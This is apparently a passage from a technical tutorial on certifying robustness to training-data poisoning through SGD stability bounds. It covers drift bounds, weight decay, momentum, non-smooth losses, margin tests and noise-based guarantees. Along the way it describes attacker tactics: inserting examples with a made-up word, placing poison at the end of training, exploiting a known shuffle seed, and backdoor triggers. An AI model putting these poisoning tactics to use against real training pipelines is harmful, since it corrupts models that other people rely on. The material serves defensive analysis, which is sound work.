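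Small steps also slow down learning. Hardt and colleagues quote a classical result for SGD on convex losses. If the starting point is at distance $D$ from the minimum of the training loss, then the average of the iterates, meaning the parameter vectors after each step, has an expected training loss above the minimum by at most

$$\frac{D^2}{2T\alpha} + \frac{L^2 \alpha}{2}$$

Suppose $D = 10$. One pass with $\alpha = 0.1$ gives an excess loss of at most 0.06 and a drift bound of 0.2 for one poisoned example. Reducing the step size to $1/\sqrt{n}$, about 0.0045, lowers the drift bound to 0.009 but raises the bound on the excess loss to 0.23, a third of the untrained model's loss of 0.69. With ten passes at the smaller step size, both bounds are lower than in the original run, at 0.025 for the excess loss and 0.09 for the drift.

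There is a limit to what the trainer can gain in this way. The part of the excess loss that comes from too little training is $D^2/(2T\alpha)$. Its product with the drift bound is always

$$\frac{LkD^2}{n}$$

because the step size, the number of passes and the batch size all cancel. In the running example with $D = 10$, the product is 0.002 for one poisoned example. If the trainer halves the drift bound by training less, this part of the bound on the excess loss doubles. Both factors are upper bounds, so an actual run may do better, but the trainer cannot prove it from these formulas. More data lowers the product, and so does a better starting point. Parameters fitted in advance to a small trusted dataset might reduce $D$ from 10 to 1, and the product would fall by a factor of 100.

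### Whether a better analysis could lower the bound

The recursion assumes that every poisoned step pushes the runs apart by the full $2\alpha L$ and that no clean step brings them back together. That looks pessimistic, since clean steps usually do reduce the distance, as the quadratic example showed. But Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, constructed a problem in which they never do. Their loss is

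$$\ell(w; (x, y)) = \tfrac{1}{2} w^{\top} A w - y\, x^{\top} w$$

where the matrix $A$ sets the curvature, which is the same for every example. They choose $A$ so that the curvature is zero along one direction $v$ of length 1, and they choose the inputs of all shared examples perpendicular to $v$. The remaining example has the input $v$ in one dataset and $-v$ in the other, with $y = 1/2$ in both.

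Each time SGD uses that example, one run moves by $\alpha_t/2$ along $v$ and the other moves the same distance in the opposite direction. Steps on the shared examples don't change either run's position along $v$, because the loss on those examples doesn't vary in that direction. The gap therefore grows by $\alpha_t$ at each use of the differing example, and the expected drift is exactly $\frac{1}{n} \sum_t \alpha_t$. To keep the gradients bounded, Zhang and colleagues replace the quadratic with a linear function outside a region that neither run leaves. They conclude that the uniform stability is at least $\frac{L}{2n} \sum_t \alpha_t$, which depends on $n$ and the step sizes in the same way as the upper bound and is a quarter of it when $L = 1$.

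A simpler example removes the factor of four. Shin and Park use losses of the form $\ell(w; z) = -zLw$, where $w$ is a single parameter and $z$ ranges from $-1$ to $1$. The gradients don't depend on $w$, so every shared example moves both runs by the same amount. Each use of an example where $z = 1$ has been replaced with $z = -1$ moves the runs exactly $2\alpha L$ further apart and adds exactly $2\alpha L^2$ to the difference in their losses at the test point $z = 1$. These losses are convex and smooth. Therefore, no proof that uses only convexity, $L$ and $\beta$ can improve the bound, even by a constant factor.

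An attacker can create a similar situation in logistic regression. Suppose a text classifier has one input feature for each word, and the attacker inserts examples that contain only a made-up word, all labelled $+1$. No clean example contains that word, so clean steps never change its weight, which stays at zero in the clean run. In the poisoned run, the first inserted example raises the weight by $\alpha p = 0.05$, because an untrained model gives each label a probability of $p = 1/2$. The drift bound for inserting one example is 0.1, half the bound for replacing one, so the true drift is already half the insertion bound.

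The gap between the weight and the bound grows with more insertions. After one pass with 50 such examples, the weight is about 1.5 and the bound is 5. With 500, the weight is about 3.9 and the bound is 50. Each inserted example makes the model more confident about the made-up word, so $p$ falls and the next gradient is shorter, but the bound counts every gradient at its maximum length. The attack still works well. The model gives a text containing only the made-up word the label $+1$ with probability 82% after 50 insertions and 98% after 500.

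Zhang and colleagues point out that the bound grows steadily with the number of steps, even though models rarely generalize worse and worse as training continues. They prove a bound for linear models that stops growing, provided that the inputs cover all relevant directions well and the trainer adds a very small amount of weight decay. But this bound applies to average stability, where the replacement example is drawn from the same distribution as the rest of the data. An attacker can choose a direction that the clean data do not cover, as with the made-up word.

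### Averaging the iterates

A trainer can return the average of the parameters over all steps instead of the parameters from the last step. Hardt and colleagues show that this roughly halves the bound on uniform stability, from $2\alpha T L^2/n$ to $\alpha T L^2/n$. A poisoned example affects only the iterates that come after its use, which are about half of them on average if its position is random.

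Averaging helps less when the guarantee must hold for every order. If the poisoned example comes first in a single pass, it affects every later iterate, and the averages of the two runs differ by almost the full $2\alpha L$. Averaging still helps over several passes, because the run has used the poisoned example only once or twice when it produces the early iterates. An example that comes first in each of $E$ passes separates the runs by up to $2\alpha L$ during the first pass, $4\alpha L$ during the second, and so on, which averages to $\alpha L(E + 1)$. For ten passes with $B = 1$, the bound falls from 2 to 1.1. Wu and colleagues prove that averaging never makes the bound worse, as long as the weights add up to 1 and do not depend on the data. Averaging only the last few iterates, another common choice, leaves the bound almost unchanged.

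### Momentum

Most practical versions of SGD use momentum. They keep a running sum $m_t$ of past gradients and move the parameters along that sum:

$$m_t = \mu\, m_{t-1} + \nabla \ell(w_t; z_{i_t}), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha m_t$$

The momentum parameter $\mu$ is between 0 and 1, commonly 0.9. This version is called the heavy-ball method. Nesterov's variant takes the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current one.

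The growth recursion fails for both because the runs have different running sums as well as different parameters after a poisoned step, so they can keep separating while they process the same clean examples. Suppose the clean losses are flat in the direction of the poisoned gradient. The separation is $2\alpha L$ at the poisoned step, grows by $2\alpha L \mu$ at the next step and $2\alpha L \mu^2$ at the one after, and approaches a total of $2\alpha L/(1 - \mu)$. With $\mu = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, one use of a poisoned example can separate the runs by $2L$ instead of $0.2L$. Dividing the step size by ten would compensate for this, and many trainers do so anyway when they add momentum.

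Nesterov's method can be far less stable on losses with varying curvature than on quadratic losses. Attia and Koren constructed a smooth convex loss on which the method, run on the full dataset at each step, has a uniform stability parameter that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This refuted a conjecture that the parameter grows at most quadratically, as it does for quadratic losses.

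Hardt and colleagues suspected in 2016 that momentum might speed up training but hurt generalization. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, show that the harm is limited on average. For smooth convex losses and any fixed $\mu$ below 1, momentum worsens their stability bound by at most a factor of order $(1 - \mu)^{-3/2}$, which is about 32 for $\mu = 0.9$. Their result covers both the heavy-ball method and Nesterov's method, and it doesn't assume a bound on the gradients, because it uses the training loss to limit their size.

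For the heavy-ball method with $\mu = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1/4$, the analysis requires a step size of at most about 0.01, whereas plain SGD is non-expansive for step sizes up to 8. With this much momentum, a step size of 0.01 moves the parameters about as fast as plain SGD with a step size of 0.1. For one pass and the same average training loss, Lei and colleagues' bound on the typical distance between the two runs is then about five times larger with momentum than without.

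This result does not cover poisoning, because Lei and colleagues also bound an average over replacement examples from the clean distribution. For the same reason, their theorem does not contradict the exponential growth that Attia and Koren found. The earlier work that Lei and colleagues review contains a lower bound, but no upper bound, for the uniform stability of the heavy-ball method on general convex losses. Li and Daescu (2026), in *A Unified Lyapunov-IQC Framework for Uniform Stability*, derive an upper bound for Nesterov's method, but assume the loss is strongly convex.

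## Adjusting the bound for regularized and non-smooth losses

The bound of $2\alpha L$ for each use of a poisoned example assumes that the separation it causes lasts until the end of training. With weight decay, each separation fades, so the expected total drift stops growing even if training continues. If the loss has kinks, steps on clean examples can widen the separation, and in the running example the bound for one poisoned example rises from 0.2 to about 45.

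### Weight decay and the fading of old differences

With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, an SGD step shrinks the parameters slightly and then subtracts the gradient of the data loss $\ell$:

$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \alpha\lambda)\,w_t - \alpha \nabla \ell(w_t; z_{i_t})$$

Factoring out $1 - \alpha\lambda$ leaves an ordinary gradient step of size $\alpha/(1 - \alpha\lambda)$, which is non-expansive if this size is at most $2/\beta$. A step on a shared example therefore multiplies the distance between the runs by at most $1 - \alpha\lambda$. Hardt and colleagues prove the same for strongly convex losses in general, with the factor $1 - \alpha\gamma$ and the condition $\alpha \le 1/\beta$. In the running example with $\gamma = 0.01$, the factor is 0.999, so the distance halves every 693 steps.

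At a poisoned step, both runs shrink their parameters by the same factor and then move by at most $\alpha L$ each. If the $k$ poisoned examples are in random positions, the expected distance satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_{t+1}] \le (1 - \alpha\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_t] + \frac{2\alpha L k}{n}$$

and summing the geometric series gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{drift}] \le \frac{2Lk}{\gamma n}\Big(1 - (1 - \alpha\gamma)^T\Big) \le \frac{2Lk}{\gamma n}$$

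This is 0.004 per poisoned example in the running example, 50 times lower than the bound without weight decay after one pass and 500 times lower than that bound after ten. The bound comes within 1% of its limit after about 4,600 steps, less than a tenth of the first pass, and further training barely raises it. The step size and batch size affect only how quickly the bound approaches its limit. For $k = 1$, multiplying the limit by $L$ gives the bound on uniform stability in Hardt and colleagues' theorem, $2L^2/(\gamma n)$.

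Their version counts the gradient of the penalty as part of $L$, so it requires projecting the parameters onto a ball after each step. For logistic regression with $\lambda = 0.01$, a ball of radius 11.8 is large enough to contain the minimum. With that radius, $L$ rises to 1.12 and the drift bound to 0.0045. Handling the shrinkage separately, as above, keeps $L = 1$ and makes the projection unnecessary.

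In *Uniform-in-Time Wasserstein Stability Bounds for (Noisy) Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zhu, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2023) also obtain a bound of order $1/n$ that holds for any length of training. They compare the probability distributions of the final parameters and assume limits on the data and on the gradients at zero, instead of a gradient bound that holds everywhere. However, their bound grows like $1/\gamma^4$ as $\gamma$ shrinks, rather than like $1/\gamma$.

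*A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) points out that similar stability results are possible when only the average loss over the data distribution is strongly convex. But this weaker condition fails in directions that the clean data do not cover, such as the weight of the made-up word in the text classifier. Training steps on clean data do not undo an attacker's change in those directions.

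The bound of order $1/(\gamma n)$ is the best possible. Zhang and colleagues show this by modifying their quadratic example so that the curvature along the direction $v$ is $\gamma$ instead of zero. Each use of the differing example still pushes the runs apart by $\alpha$, but with $\gamma = \beta/2$ and $\alpha = 1/(2\beta)$, every step also multiplies the existing gap by $3/4$. They conclude that the uniform stability is at least $1/(16\gamma n)$. Linear losses with weight decay show that the constant in the drift bound can't be improved either. If the replacement changes an example's slope from $-L$ to $L$, each use of that example adds exactly $2\alpha L$ to the gap, every step multiplies the existing gap by exactly $1 - \alpha\lambda$, and the expected drift approaches $2L/(\lambda n)$.

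### What strong weight decay costs

Zhang and colleagues warn that a penalty of constant strength keeps the training loss from getting sufficiently low, though they do not measure the effect. A simple estimate is possible if the parameters with the lowest training loss are at distance $D$ from zero. The penalty there is $\lambda D^2/2$, so the minimum of the penalized loss has a training loss at most that much higher. With $D = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the limit is 0.5, which is most of the untrained model's loss of 0.69. Multiplying this cost by the drift bound gives

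$$\frac{\lambda D^2}{2} \cdot \frac{2Lk}{\lambda n} = \frac{LkD^2}{n}$$

This product is the same when a trainer lowers the drift bound by training less. Judging by these bounds alone, weight decay offers no better tradeoff for stability than training less does.

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the weight of the made-up word settles where the gradient of the penalty cancels the gradient from the inserted examples, at about 0.05 for 50 insertions and 0.4 for 500. The model then assigns the label $+1$ to a text containing only that word with probability 51% for 50 insertions and 60% for 500, compared with 82% and 98% without weight decay. But a genuine word that appeared alone in 500 positive texts would also end up with a weight of 0.4, so the model would learn little from it.

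Much weaker weight decay still helps in long training runs. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, it raises the training loss by at most 0.005 for $D = 10$. The bound for one poisoned example after one pass is 0.16, only slightly below the 0.2 without weight decay, but after ten passes it is 0.4 instead of 2.

### Poison at the end of training

The average of 0.004 conceals large differences between positions in the training order. For a given order, the bound is

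$$\text{drift} \le 2\alpha L \sum_{t \in P} (1 - \alpha\gamma)^{T-t}$$

where $P$ is again the set of steps that use a poisoned example. In a single pass with $\gamma = 0.01$, a poisoned example in the first half contributes less than $10^{-11}$. At the very last step it contributes the full $2\alpha L = 0.2$, fifty times the average, because no later step shrinks the separation. If 50 poisoned examples come at the end, the bound is 9.8, almost the same as the 10 without weight decay.

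An attacker may not need a data ordering attack to get the last position. If a trainer processes records in order of arrival, the attacker can submit just before the deadline.

If the trainer shuffles the data secretly, the attacker must choose the poisoned examples without knowing where they will fall in the training order. A single poisoned example then has a 1.4% chance of falling in the last 693 steps, where it adds more than 0.1 to the bound. With more poisoned examples, the bound varies less relative to its mean. For 500 of them, it has a mean of 2 over random orders and a standard deviation of about 0.4. An attacker who could place all 500 at the end would raise it to 79.

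The seed must be unpredictable, because an attacker can use a fixed seed in published code to compute the order in advance. Retraining also gives the attacker more chances. If the trainer retrains every day with a new shuffle, a poisoned example that stays in the dataset will land in the last 693 steps about once every 72 days.

Two changes to the training procedure make a poisoned example's position almost irrelevant, so the trainer no longer depends on secrecy. The simpler one is to return the average of all iterates. One use of a poisoned example separates the next pair of iterates by at most $2\alpha L$, the pair after that by at most $2\alpha L(1 - \alpha\gamma)$, and so on, for a total of at most $2L/\gamma$. Dividing by the number of steps and counting one use per pass gives $2Lk/(\gamma n)$. This matches the earlier average, but it now holds for every order.

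The trainer can also decrease the step size as $1/(\gamma t)$, for which Hardt and colleagues prove a stability bound of order $1/(\gamma n)$. Later poisoned steps are smaller, but the separations caused by earlier ones have more time to shrink. These two effects cancel, so each use of a poisoned example contributes about $2L/(\gamma T)$ regardless of when it occurs. The step size needs a lower cap for the first few steps, because $1/(\gamma t)$ starts at 100 in the running example, far above the limit for non-expansive updates.

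When the loss is not convex, poisoned examples can do more harm if they are processed early rather than late. Hardt and colleagues trained pairs of AlexNet models, which are multilayer image classifiers, on datasets that differed in one example. The parameters diverged considerably less when the differing example came at the end of each pass than at the beginning.

### Why kinks let clean steps separate the runs

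Some common losses are convex but not smooth. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is

$$\ell(w; (x, y)) = \max\big(0,\ 1 - y\langle w, x\rangle\big)$$

The hinge loss is zero when the score is on the correct side by a margin of at least 1, and rises linearly as the margin falls below 1. With inputs of norm at most 1, it has Lipschitz constant $L = 1$, but its gradient jumps at the kink, so it has no finite smoothness constant $\beta$. Suppose the loss is $\max(0, 1 - w)$ for a single parameter $w$, the two runs are at 0.99 and 1.01, and the step size is $\alpha = 0.1$. A step on an example that both runs share moves the first run to 1.09 and leaves the second at 1.01, so the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.08.

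In one dimension such overshooting cannot build up, because a shared step never leaves a gap larger than both the previous gap and $2\alpha L$. In several dimensions, the difference $g$ between the two gradients can be perpendicular to the gap, and then every step can lengthen it. In the expansion of the square from the smooth case, the inner product is still not negative, but without smoothness there is no co-coercivity to offset the last term, $\alpha^2\|g\|^2$. Since $\|g\| \le 2L$, this leaves

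$$\|G(u) - G(v)\|^2 \le \|u - v\|^2 + 4\alpha^2L^2$$

Each shared step can thus add $4\alpha^2L^2$ to the squared distance, and after $T$ steps this amounts to a distance of $2\alpha L\sqrt{T}$.

Each poisoned step adds at most $2\alpha L$ to the distance itself, as before. For $E$ shuffled passes with one example per step, the result is

$$\text{drift} \le 2\alpha L\sqrt{T} + 2\alpha L E k$$

Bassily and colleagues prove this bound with $4\alpha L$ in the second term because they use the squared distance at the poisoned steps too. Applying the triangle inequality at those steps gives the smaller constant.

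The first term appears only once, however many examples the attacker controls, because the proof compares the clean run directly with the fully poisoned run. Clean steps can add only a limited amount to the squared distance between the two runs. Replacing one example at a time and adding up the drifts would count the term $k$ times. In the running example, with the hinge loss, one pass and 50 poisoned examples, the direct comparison gives a bound of 55, while replacing examples one at a time gives about 2,250.

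The table compares the bounds after one pass with $\alpha = 0.1$ and one example per step. The columns with weight decay use the logistic loss and $\gamma = 0.01$.

| Poisoned examples | Logistic loss, any order | Weight decay, average over random orders | Weight decay, poison at the end | Hinge loss, any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.2 | 45 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 55 |
| 500 | 100 | 2 | 79 | 145 |

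The extra term counts only the steps after the first use of a poisoned example, so with the hinge loss the bound is larger when poison is used early in training. Support vector machines usually include weight decay, which limits the extra term as well, so that it levels off at about $L\sqrt{2\alpha/\lambda}$, or 4.5 for $\lambda = 0.01$, instead of reaching 45 after one pass and 141 after ten. Unlike the poison's own contribution, this limit does not shrink as the dataset grows.

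### Smaller steps and far more of them

With $L = 1$ and a parameter ball of radius 1, the extra term alone makes the bound vacuous after one pass with $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{n}$. Bassily and colleagues show that taking many more, much smaller steps gives a useful bound. With $\alpha = n^{-3/2}$ and $T = n^2$, the extra term is $2/\sqrt{n}$ and the second term is $2k/\sqrt{n}$. For $n = 50{,}000$ and one poisoned example, each is 0.009. The training loss still comes within order $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its minimum.

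This takes 2.5 billion steps, or 50,000 passes. A smooth loss needs only one pass of 50,000 steps for a drift bound of 0.009. Each of the 2.5 billion steps has a size of about $9 \times 10^{-8}$, close to the spacing of single-precision numbers just below 1, so rounding could erase many updates unless the trainer uses double precision. With five million examples, the run would take 25 trillion steps. Bassily and colleagues call $n^2$ steps impractical for large datasets.

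Changing the step-size schedule cannot bring the number of steps $T$ below order $n^2$ if the trainer relies on the same bounds. To bring the training loss within order $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its minimum, the step sizes must add up to at least order $\sqrt{n}$. To keep the extra term at order $1/\sqrt{n}$, the square root of the sum of their squares must be at most of that order. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the step sizes is at most $\sqrt{T}$ times that square root, so $\sqrt{T}$ must be at least of order $n$.

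### Whether the extra term is real

Bassily and colleagues also constructed a problem in which the drift really does grow like $\alpha\sqrt{T}$. Every clean example has the loss

$$\max(0,\ w_1 - \nu,\ \dots,\ w_D - \nu)$$

with a tiny positive $\nu$. Training starts at $w = 0$, where this loss is flat, so the clean run never moves. The replaced example has a linear loss with a very small slope, and its first use raises every coordinate just above $\nu$. From then on the clean examples have a non-zero gradient. Their loss depends only on the largest coordinate, so the next step lowers one coordinate by $\alpha$. Another coordinate is now the largest, and the following step lowers that one. Each such step is at right angles to the earlier ones, which is why the distance from the clean run grows like $\alpha\sqrt{T}$.

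The poisoned example only starts this movement, and clean examples cause the rest of it. The attacker can make the poisoned example's gradient arbitrarily small, so clipping it more tightly gives no protection.

The construction also depends on starting SGD right next to the kinks and on letting the attacker decide which coordinate a step lowers when several are tied. The number of parameters must be at least the number of steps or $1/\alpha^2$, whichever is smaller. Bassily and colleagues note that the construction would fail with a random starting point, and they leave open whether a more robust one exists.

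Later work found the same $\alpha\sqrt{T}$ in the loss on fresh data. Classical theory guarantees that one pass with $\alpha$ of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ brings this loss within order $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the best possible. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, prove that a second pass can raise the excess loss to a level that does not shrink with $n$. In their construction, the parameters store a record of the training examples during the first pass. The gradients in the second pass depend on that record, and they move the parameters towards values that fit all the training examples but have a higher loss on about half of new ones.

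From the second pass on, the worst-case excess loss is of order $1/(\alpha T) + \alpha\sqrt{T}$, capped at a constant. SGD with replacement can overfit in the same way after roughly $n \log n$ steps, when it has probably seen every example. The construction uses more than 500 parameters per training example. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave the smooth case open.

A good loss on fresh data after one pass is not evidence that the drift is small. The classical guarantee of a good loss after one pass applies to non-smooth loss functions, yet in Bassily and colleagues' construction, replacing one example moves the parameters by a constant distance during that pass.

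### Removing the effect of the kink

For the hinge loss, a trainer can get the smaller bound back without billions of steps. One method is to replace each gradient step with a proximal step, which chooses the next parameters by solving a small minimization problem:

$$w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w \Big( \alpha\,\ell(w; z_{i_t}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|w - w_t\|^2 \Big)$$

With the hinge loss, a proximal step is an ordinary step that stops at the kink instead of overshooting it. In the one-dimensional example, the run at 0.99 moves to 1 and the gap shrinks from 0.02 to 0.01. Hardt and colleagues give R. Tyrrell Rockafellar's proof that proximal steps on a convex function never increase the distance between two points, even if the function has kinks. A proximal step also moves the parameters by at most $\alpha L$. The drift is therefore at most $2\alpha LEk$ again, with no limit on the step size.

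The trainer can also round off the kink. If the slope of the loss changes steadily from $-1$ to $0$ over an interval of width $h$, the loss is smooth with $\beta = 1/h$, and the condition $\alpha \le 2/\beta$ becomes $h \ge \alpha/2$. For $\alpha = 0.1$, a width of 0.05 is enough. At that width, the rounded loss differs from the hinge loss by at most $h/8$, about 0.006. The bound for one poisoned example and one pass falls from 45 to 0.2.

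## Turning a drift bound into a guarantee about predictions

A drift bound limits how far an attacker can move a model's parameters, but users see only its predictions. For a linear classifier, one inequality connects the two. Let $w$ be the parameters of the clean run and $w'$ those of the poisoned run. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$|\langle w, x \rangle - \langle w', x \rangle| \le \|w - w'\| \, \|x\|$$

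so the poison can shift the score of an input by at most the drift times the norm of the input. The predicted label is the sign of the score. It therefore cannot flip as long as

$$|\langle w, x \rangle| > \text{drift} \cdot \|x\|$$

### The margin test

In the running example with ten passes and batches of 100, the drift bound is 0.02 per poisoned example. An input of norm 1 with a clean score of 1.5 has a predicted probability of 82%. Replacing 74 examples can lower this score by at most 1.48, so no such attack can flip the prediction. With 75 replacements the limit is 1.5, and the bound no longer rules out a flip. If the attacker can only insert examples, the bound per example is halved, so 149 insertions cannot flip the prediction. Rescaling the input does not change these counts, because its score and norm change by the same factor.

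A bound on uniform stability, which limits the change in the loss, gives a weaker test. The logistic loss at a score of 1.5 is 0.20, and the label flips when the loss reaches $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The loss changes by at most $L = 1$ per unit of drift, so this test guarantees the prediction against only 24 poisoned examples. The test is weaker because the bound allows for a slope of 1, while the slope of the loss never exceeds 0.5 between the scores 0 and 1.5.

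With more than two classes, the margin is the gap between the two highest scores. Multi-class logistic regression with bias terms has $L = 2$ for inputs of norm at most 1, which doubles the drift bound to 0.04 per poisoned example. The gap can change by up to twice the drift, or 0.08 per poisoned example. One factor of $\sqrt{2}$ comes from the parameters of the two classes, which can move in opposite directions, and the other from the bias, which acts as an extra feature with the value 1. A gap of 1.5 therefore stays positive with up to 18 poisoned examples.

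By the same test, accuracy on a test set can fall by at most the fraction of inputs that the clean model classifies correctly but with too small a margin. This bound is pessimistic because it treats each input as if the attacker had aimed the whole drift at it, and a single drift vector cannot point at every input at once. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses the term "pointwise" for defences that give each test input its own guarantee, unlike earlier ones, which dealt only with overall accuracy on the test distribution.

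### Testing with only the poisoned model

A defender who suspects poisoning doesn't have the clean score. But the distance between $w$ and $w'$ is the same in both directions, so the test also works with the score of the poisoned model. If $c$ is the drift bound per poisoned example and

$$|\langle w', x \rangle| > k c \|x\|$$

then training on the clean data in the same order would have given the same label. The value of $c$ depends on the training settings and on $L$, so the defender can compute it without any clean data. The defender doesn't know $k$ either, but can report the largest $k$ that passes the test for each prediction. If the deployed model gives an input of norm 1 a score of 1.5, no set of 74 replaced examples can be responsible for the label.

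An attacker can defeat this check without flipping the prediction. Suppose the clean score is 1.5 and 50 poisoned examples lower it to 0.5. The label stays the same, but a score of 0.5 passes the check only for $k$ up to 24, so a defender allowing for 50 poisoned examples can't confirm the label. The check is guaranteed to pass only if the clean score exceeds twice the drift bound, because the poison may lower the score by as much as the bound, and the remaining score must still exceed the bound. A clean score of 1.5 meets this condition for up to 37 poisoned examples. From 38 to 74, the poison can't flip the prediction, but the defender may be unable to show this.

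The conclusion also depends on the assumed $k$. In the text classifier with the made-up word, 500 inserted examples gave that word a weight of about 3.9 after one pass, and the bound was 0.1 per insertion. A text containing only that word passes the test for up to 38 insertions. A defender who assumes the attacker inserted at most 38 examples would wrongly conclude that the clean model also labels this text $+1$.

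A prediction that passes the test can still be wrong, because the clean model may be wrong too. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) also distinguishes certifying that a prediction is stable from certifying that it is correct.

A backdoor attacker changes the test input as well as the training data. Let $x$ be the original input and $x'$ the version with the trigger. The poisoned model's score on $x'$ and the clean model's score on $x$ then satisfy

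$$|\langle w', x' \rangle - \langle w, x \rangle| \le \|w'\| \, \|x' - x\| + \text{drift} \cdot \|x\|$$

The defender knows $\|w'\|$ but has to assume a limit on the size of the trigger. If $\|w'\| = 10$ and the trigger changes the input by at most 0.05, it can change the score by up to 0.5. A score of 1.5 then leaves a margin of 1.0 for the poison, which is enough for 49 poisoned examples instead of 74. A trigger of size 0.15 can use up the whole margin, even if the training data are clean.

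### When chance decides how often the run uses the poison

The figures so far are for shuffled passes and hold for every order of the data. When the trainer samples with replacement, the number of poisoned steps has a binomial distribution with $T$ trials and success probability $k/n$. For smooth convex losses with a constant step size, the drift is at most $2\alpha L$ times this number.

Suppose the attacker controls $k = 10$ of 50,000 examples and the run takes 50,000 steps with $\alpha = 0.1$ and one example per step. Such runs take 10 poisoned steps on average, but 1 in 1,000 may take more than 21. The table compares the resulting guarantees with the one for a shuffled pass.

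| Guarantee | Poisoned steps | Drift bound |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling with replacement, in expectation | 10 | 2 |
| Sampling with replacement, with probability 99.9% | 21 | 4.2 |
| Sampling with replacement, attacker knows the seed | about 65 | about 13 |
| One shuffled pass, any order | 10 | 2 |

A bound on the expected drift is a weak guarantee about the one model that the trainer deploys. If the trainer has only that bound, the best general tool is Markov's inequality, which shows only that the drift exceeds 2,000 in at most 0.1% of runs. Counting the poisoned steps lowers that threshold to 4.2. Because this limit applies to the parameters, it covers predictions on all inputs at once, without a separate allowance for each.

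Requiring the guarantee to hold with high probability, rather than on average, loosens it proportionally more when $k$ is small. A single poisoned example appears once on average, but its 99.9th percentile is five appearances. For 100 poisoned examples, the 99.9th percentile is about 132 appearances in total, only a third above the mean. The guarantee also weakens with repeated retraining. If each run has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the limit, the chance that at least one of 365 daily runs exceeds it is about 31%.

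Bassily and colleagues also give a high-probability bound for sampling with replacement, but it allows for $\sqrt{T}$ more uses of a replaced example than the average. This loosens their bound only a little, because kinks in the loss already add a term of the same size. For a smooth loss, it would make the bound far too loose. With 50,000 steps, it would allow for 224 extra uses of an example that the run uses once on average. Their stated failure probability of $e^{-n/2}$ is too small, but this makes no practical difference, because the true probability for $n = 50{,}000$ is still below $10^{-400}$.

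The literature on generalization has a similar problem. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, call it a notable weakness that most stability-based bounds hold only in expectation, and they prove much stronger bounds that hold with high probability. That probability is partly over the random draw of training examples, so their result does not cover examples that an attacker chose. A guarantee against poisoning can rely only on the randomness in the trainer's own draws.

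Even that chance disappears if the attacker knows the seed. In 50,000 draws with replacement from 50,000 examples, most examples appear at most twice, but a few appear seven or eight times. An attacker who knows the seed can compute the draws in advance and replace the ten examples that appear most often. The run then takes about 65 poisoned steps, and the drift bound rises to about 13. The expected drift is still at most 2 for any fixed choice of ten examples, but that is an average over seeds, and this attacker chooses the examples to suit the seed the trainer will use.

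A trainer can get a guarantee for a fixed seed by counting how often each index occurs in the planned run and adding up the $k$ largest counts. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knew the seed in advance. Shuffled passes are simpler because every count is the same. With a constant step size and no weight decay, the bound is no higher for an attacker who knows the order.

### Adding noise to the trained model

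The margin test is for individual predictions. To limit the chance of any bad outcome, whatever it is, the trainer can add random noise to the final parameters and release the sum $w + \kappa$. Wu and colleagues do this to protect privacy. Let $\Delta$ be the drift bound for one replaced example. They draw the noise vector $\kappa$ from a distribution with density

$$p(\kappa) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\varepsilon \|\kappa\|}{\Delta}\right)$$

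Here $\varepsilon$ is a privacy parameter that the trainer chooses, and smaller values mean more noise. Replacing $k$ examples moves the centre of this distribution by at most $k\Delta$. By the triangle inequality, that changes the density at any point by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. So for any set of bad models,

$$\Pr[\text{bad} \mid S'] \le e^{k\varepsilon} \, \Pr[\text{bad} \mid S]$$

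For $k = 1$ this is $\varepsilon$-differential privacy, and the extension to larger $k$ has the name group privacy.

Ma and colleagues prove the inequality for the expected value of any attack objective that is always positive or always negative. The probability of a bad outcome is a special case. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the noise leads to a bad model with probability 0.1% when the data are clean. Ten poisoned examples can raise this probability to at most 0.27%, and 50 can raise it to at most 15%. With 70 or more, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no guarantee. Raising the probability tenfold requires at least $\ln(10)/\varepsilon$ poisoned examples, which rounds up to 24.

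Ma and colleagues also attacked private learners and found that their attacks did less damage than the bound allows. They suggest that the bound may be loose because it ignores how the learner works, or that better attacks may exist. In one experiment with $\varepsilon = 1$, they altered 100 of 1,598 wine samples to make a bad wine look good, and moved the prediction towards their target. The bound does not rule this out, since it allows a change by a factor of $e^{100}$.

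The noise must be large to give useful protection. Its average length is $d\Delta/\varepsilon$ for a model with $d$ parameters. With $\Delta = 0.02$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $d = 100$, that is 20, twice the length of a parameter vector of norm 10. Most of the noise is perpendicular to any given input, but it still typically changes the score of an input of norm 1 by about 2, enough to flip many predictions whose clean score is 1.5. Wu and colleagues reduce $d$ by random projection and find that larger batches help by lowering $\Delta$.

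Gaussian noise avoids the dependence on $d$ for individual scores. Wu and colleagues use a standard deviation slightly above $\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}\,\Delta/\varepsilon$ in each coordinate, which is about 0.97 for the same example with $\delta = 10^{-5}$. In exchange, the guarantee has a small additive term $\delta$. For $k$ poisoned examples it becomes

$$\Pr[\text{bad} \mid S'] \le e^{k\varepsilon} \, \Pr[\text{bad} \mid S] + \frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1} \, \delta$$

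a formula that *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) also uses to certify predictions. For $k = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor in front of $\delta$ is about 16, so the limit on the bad outcome rises only from 0.27% to 0.29%.

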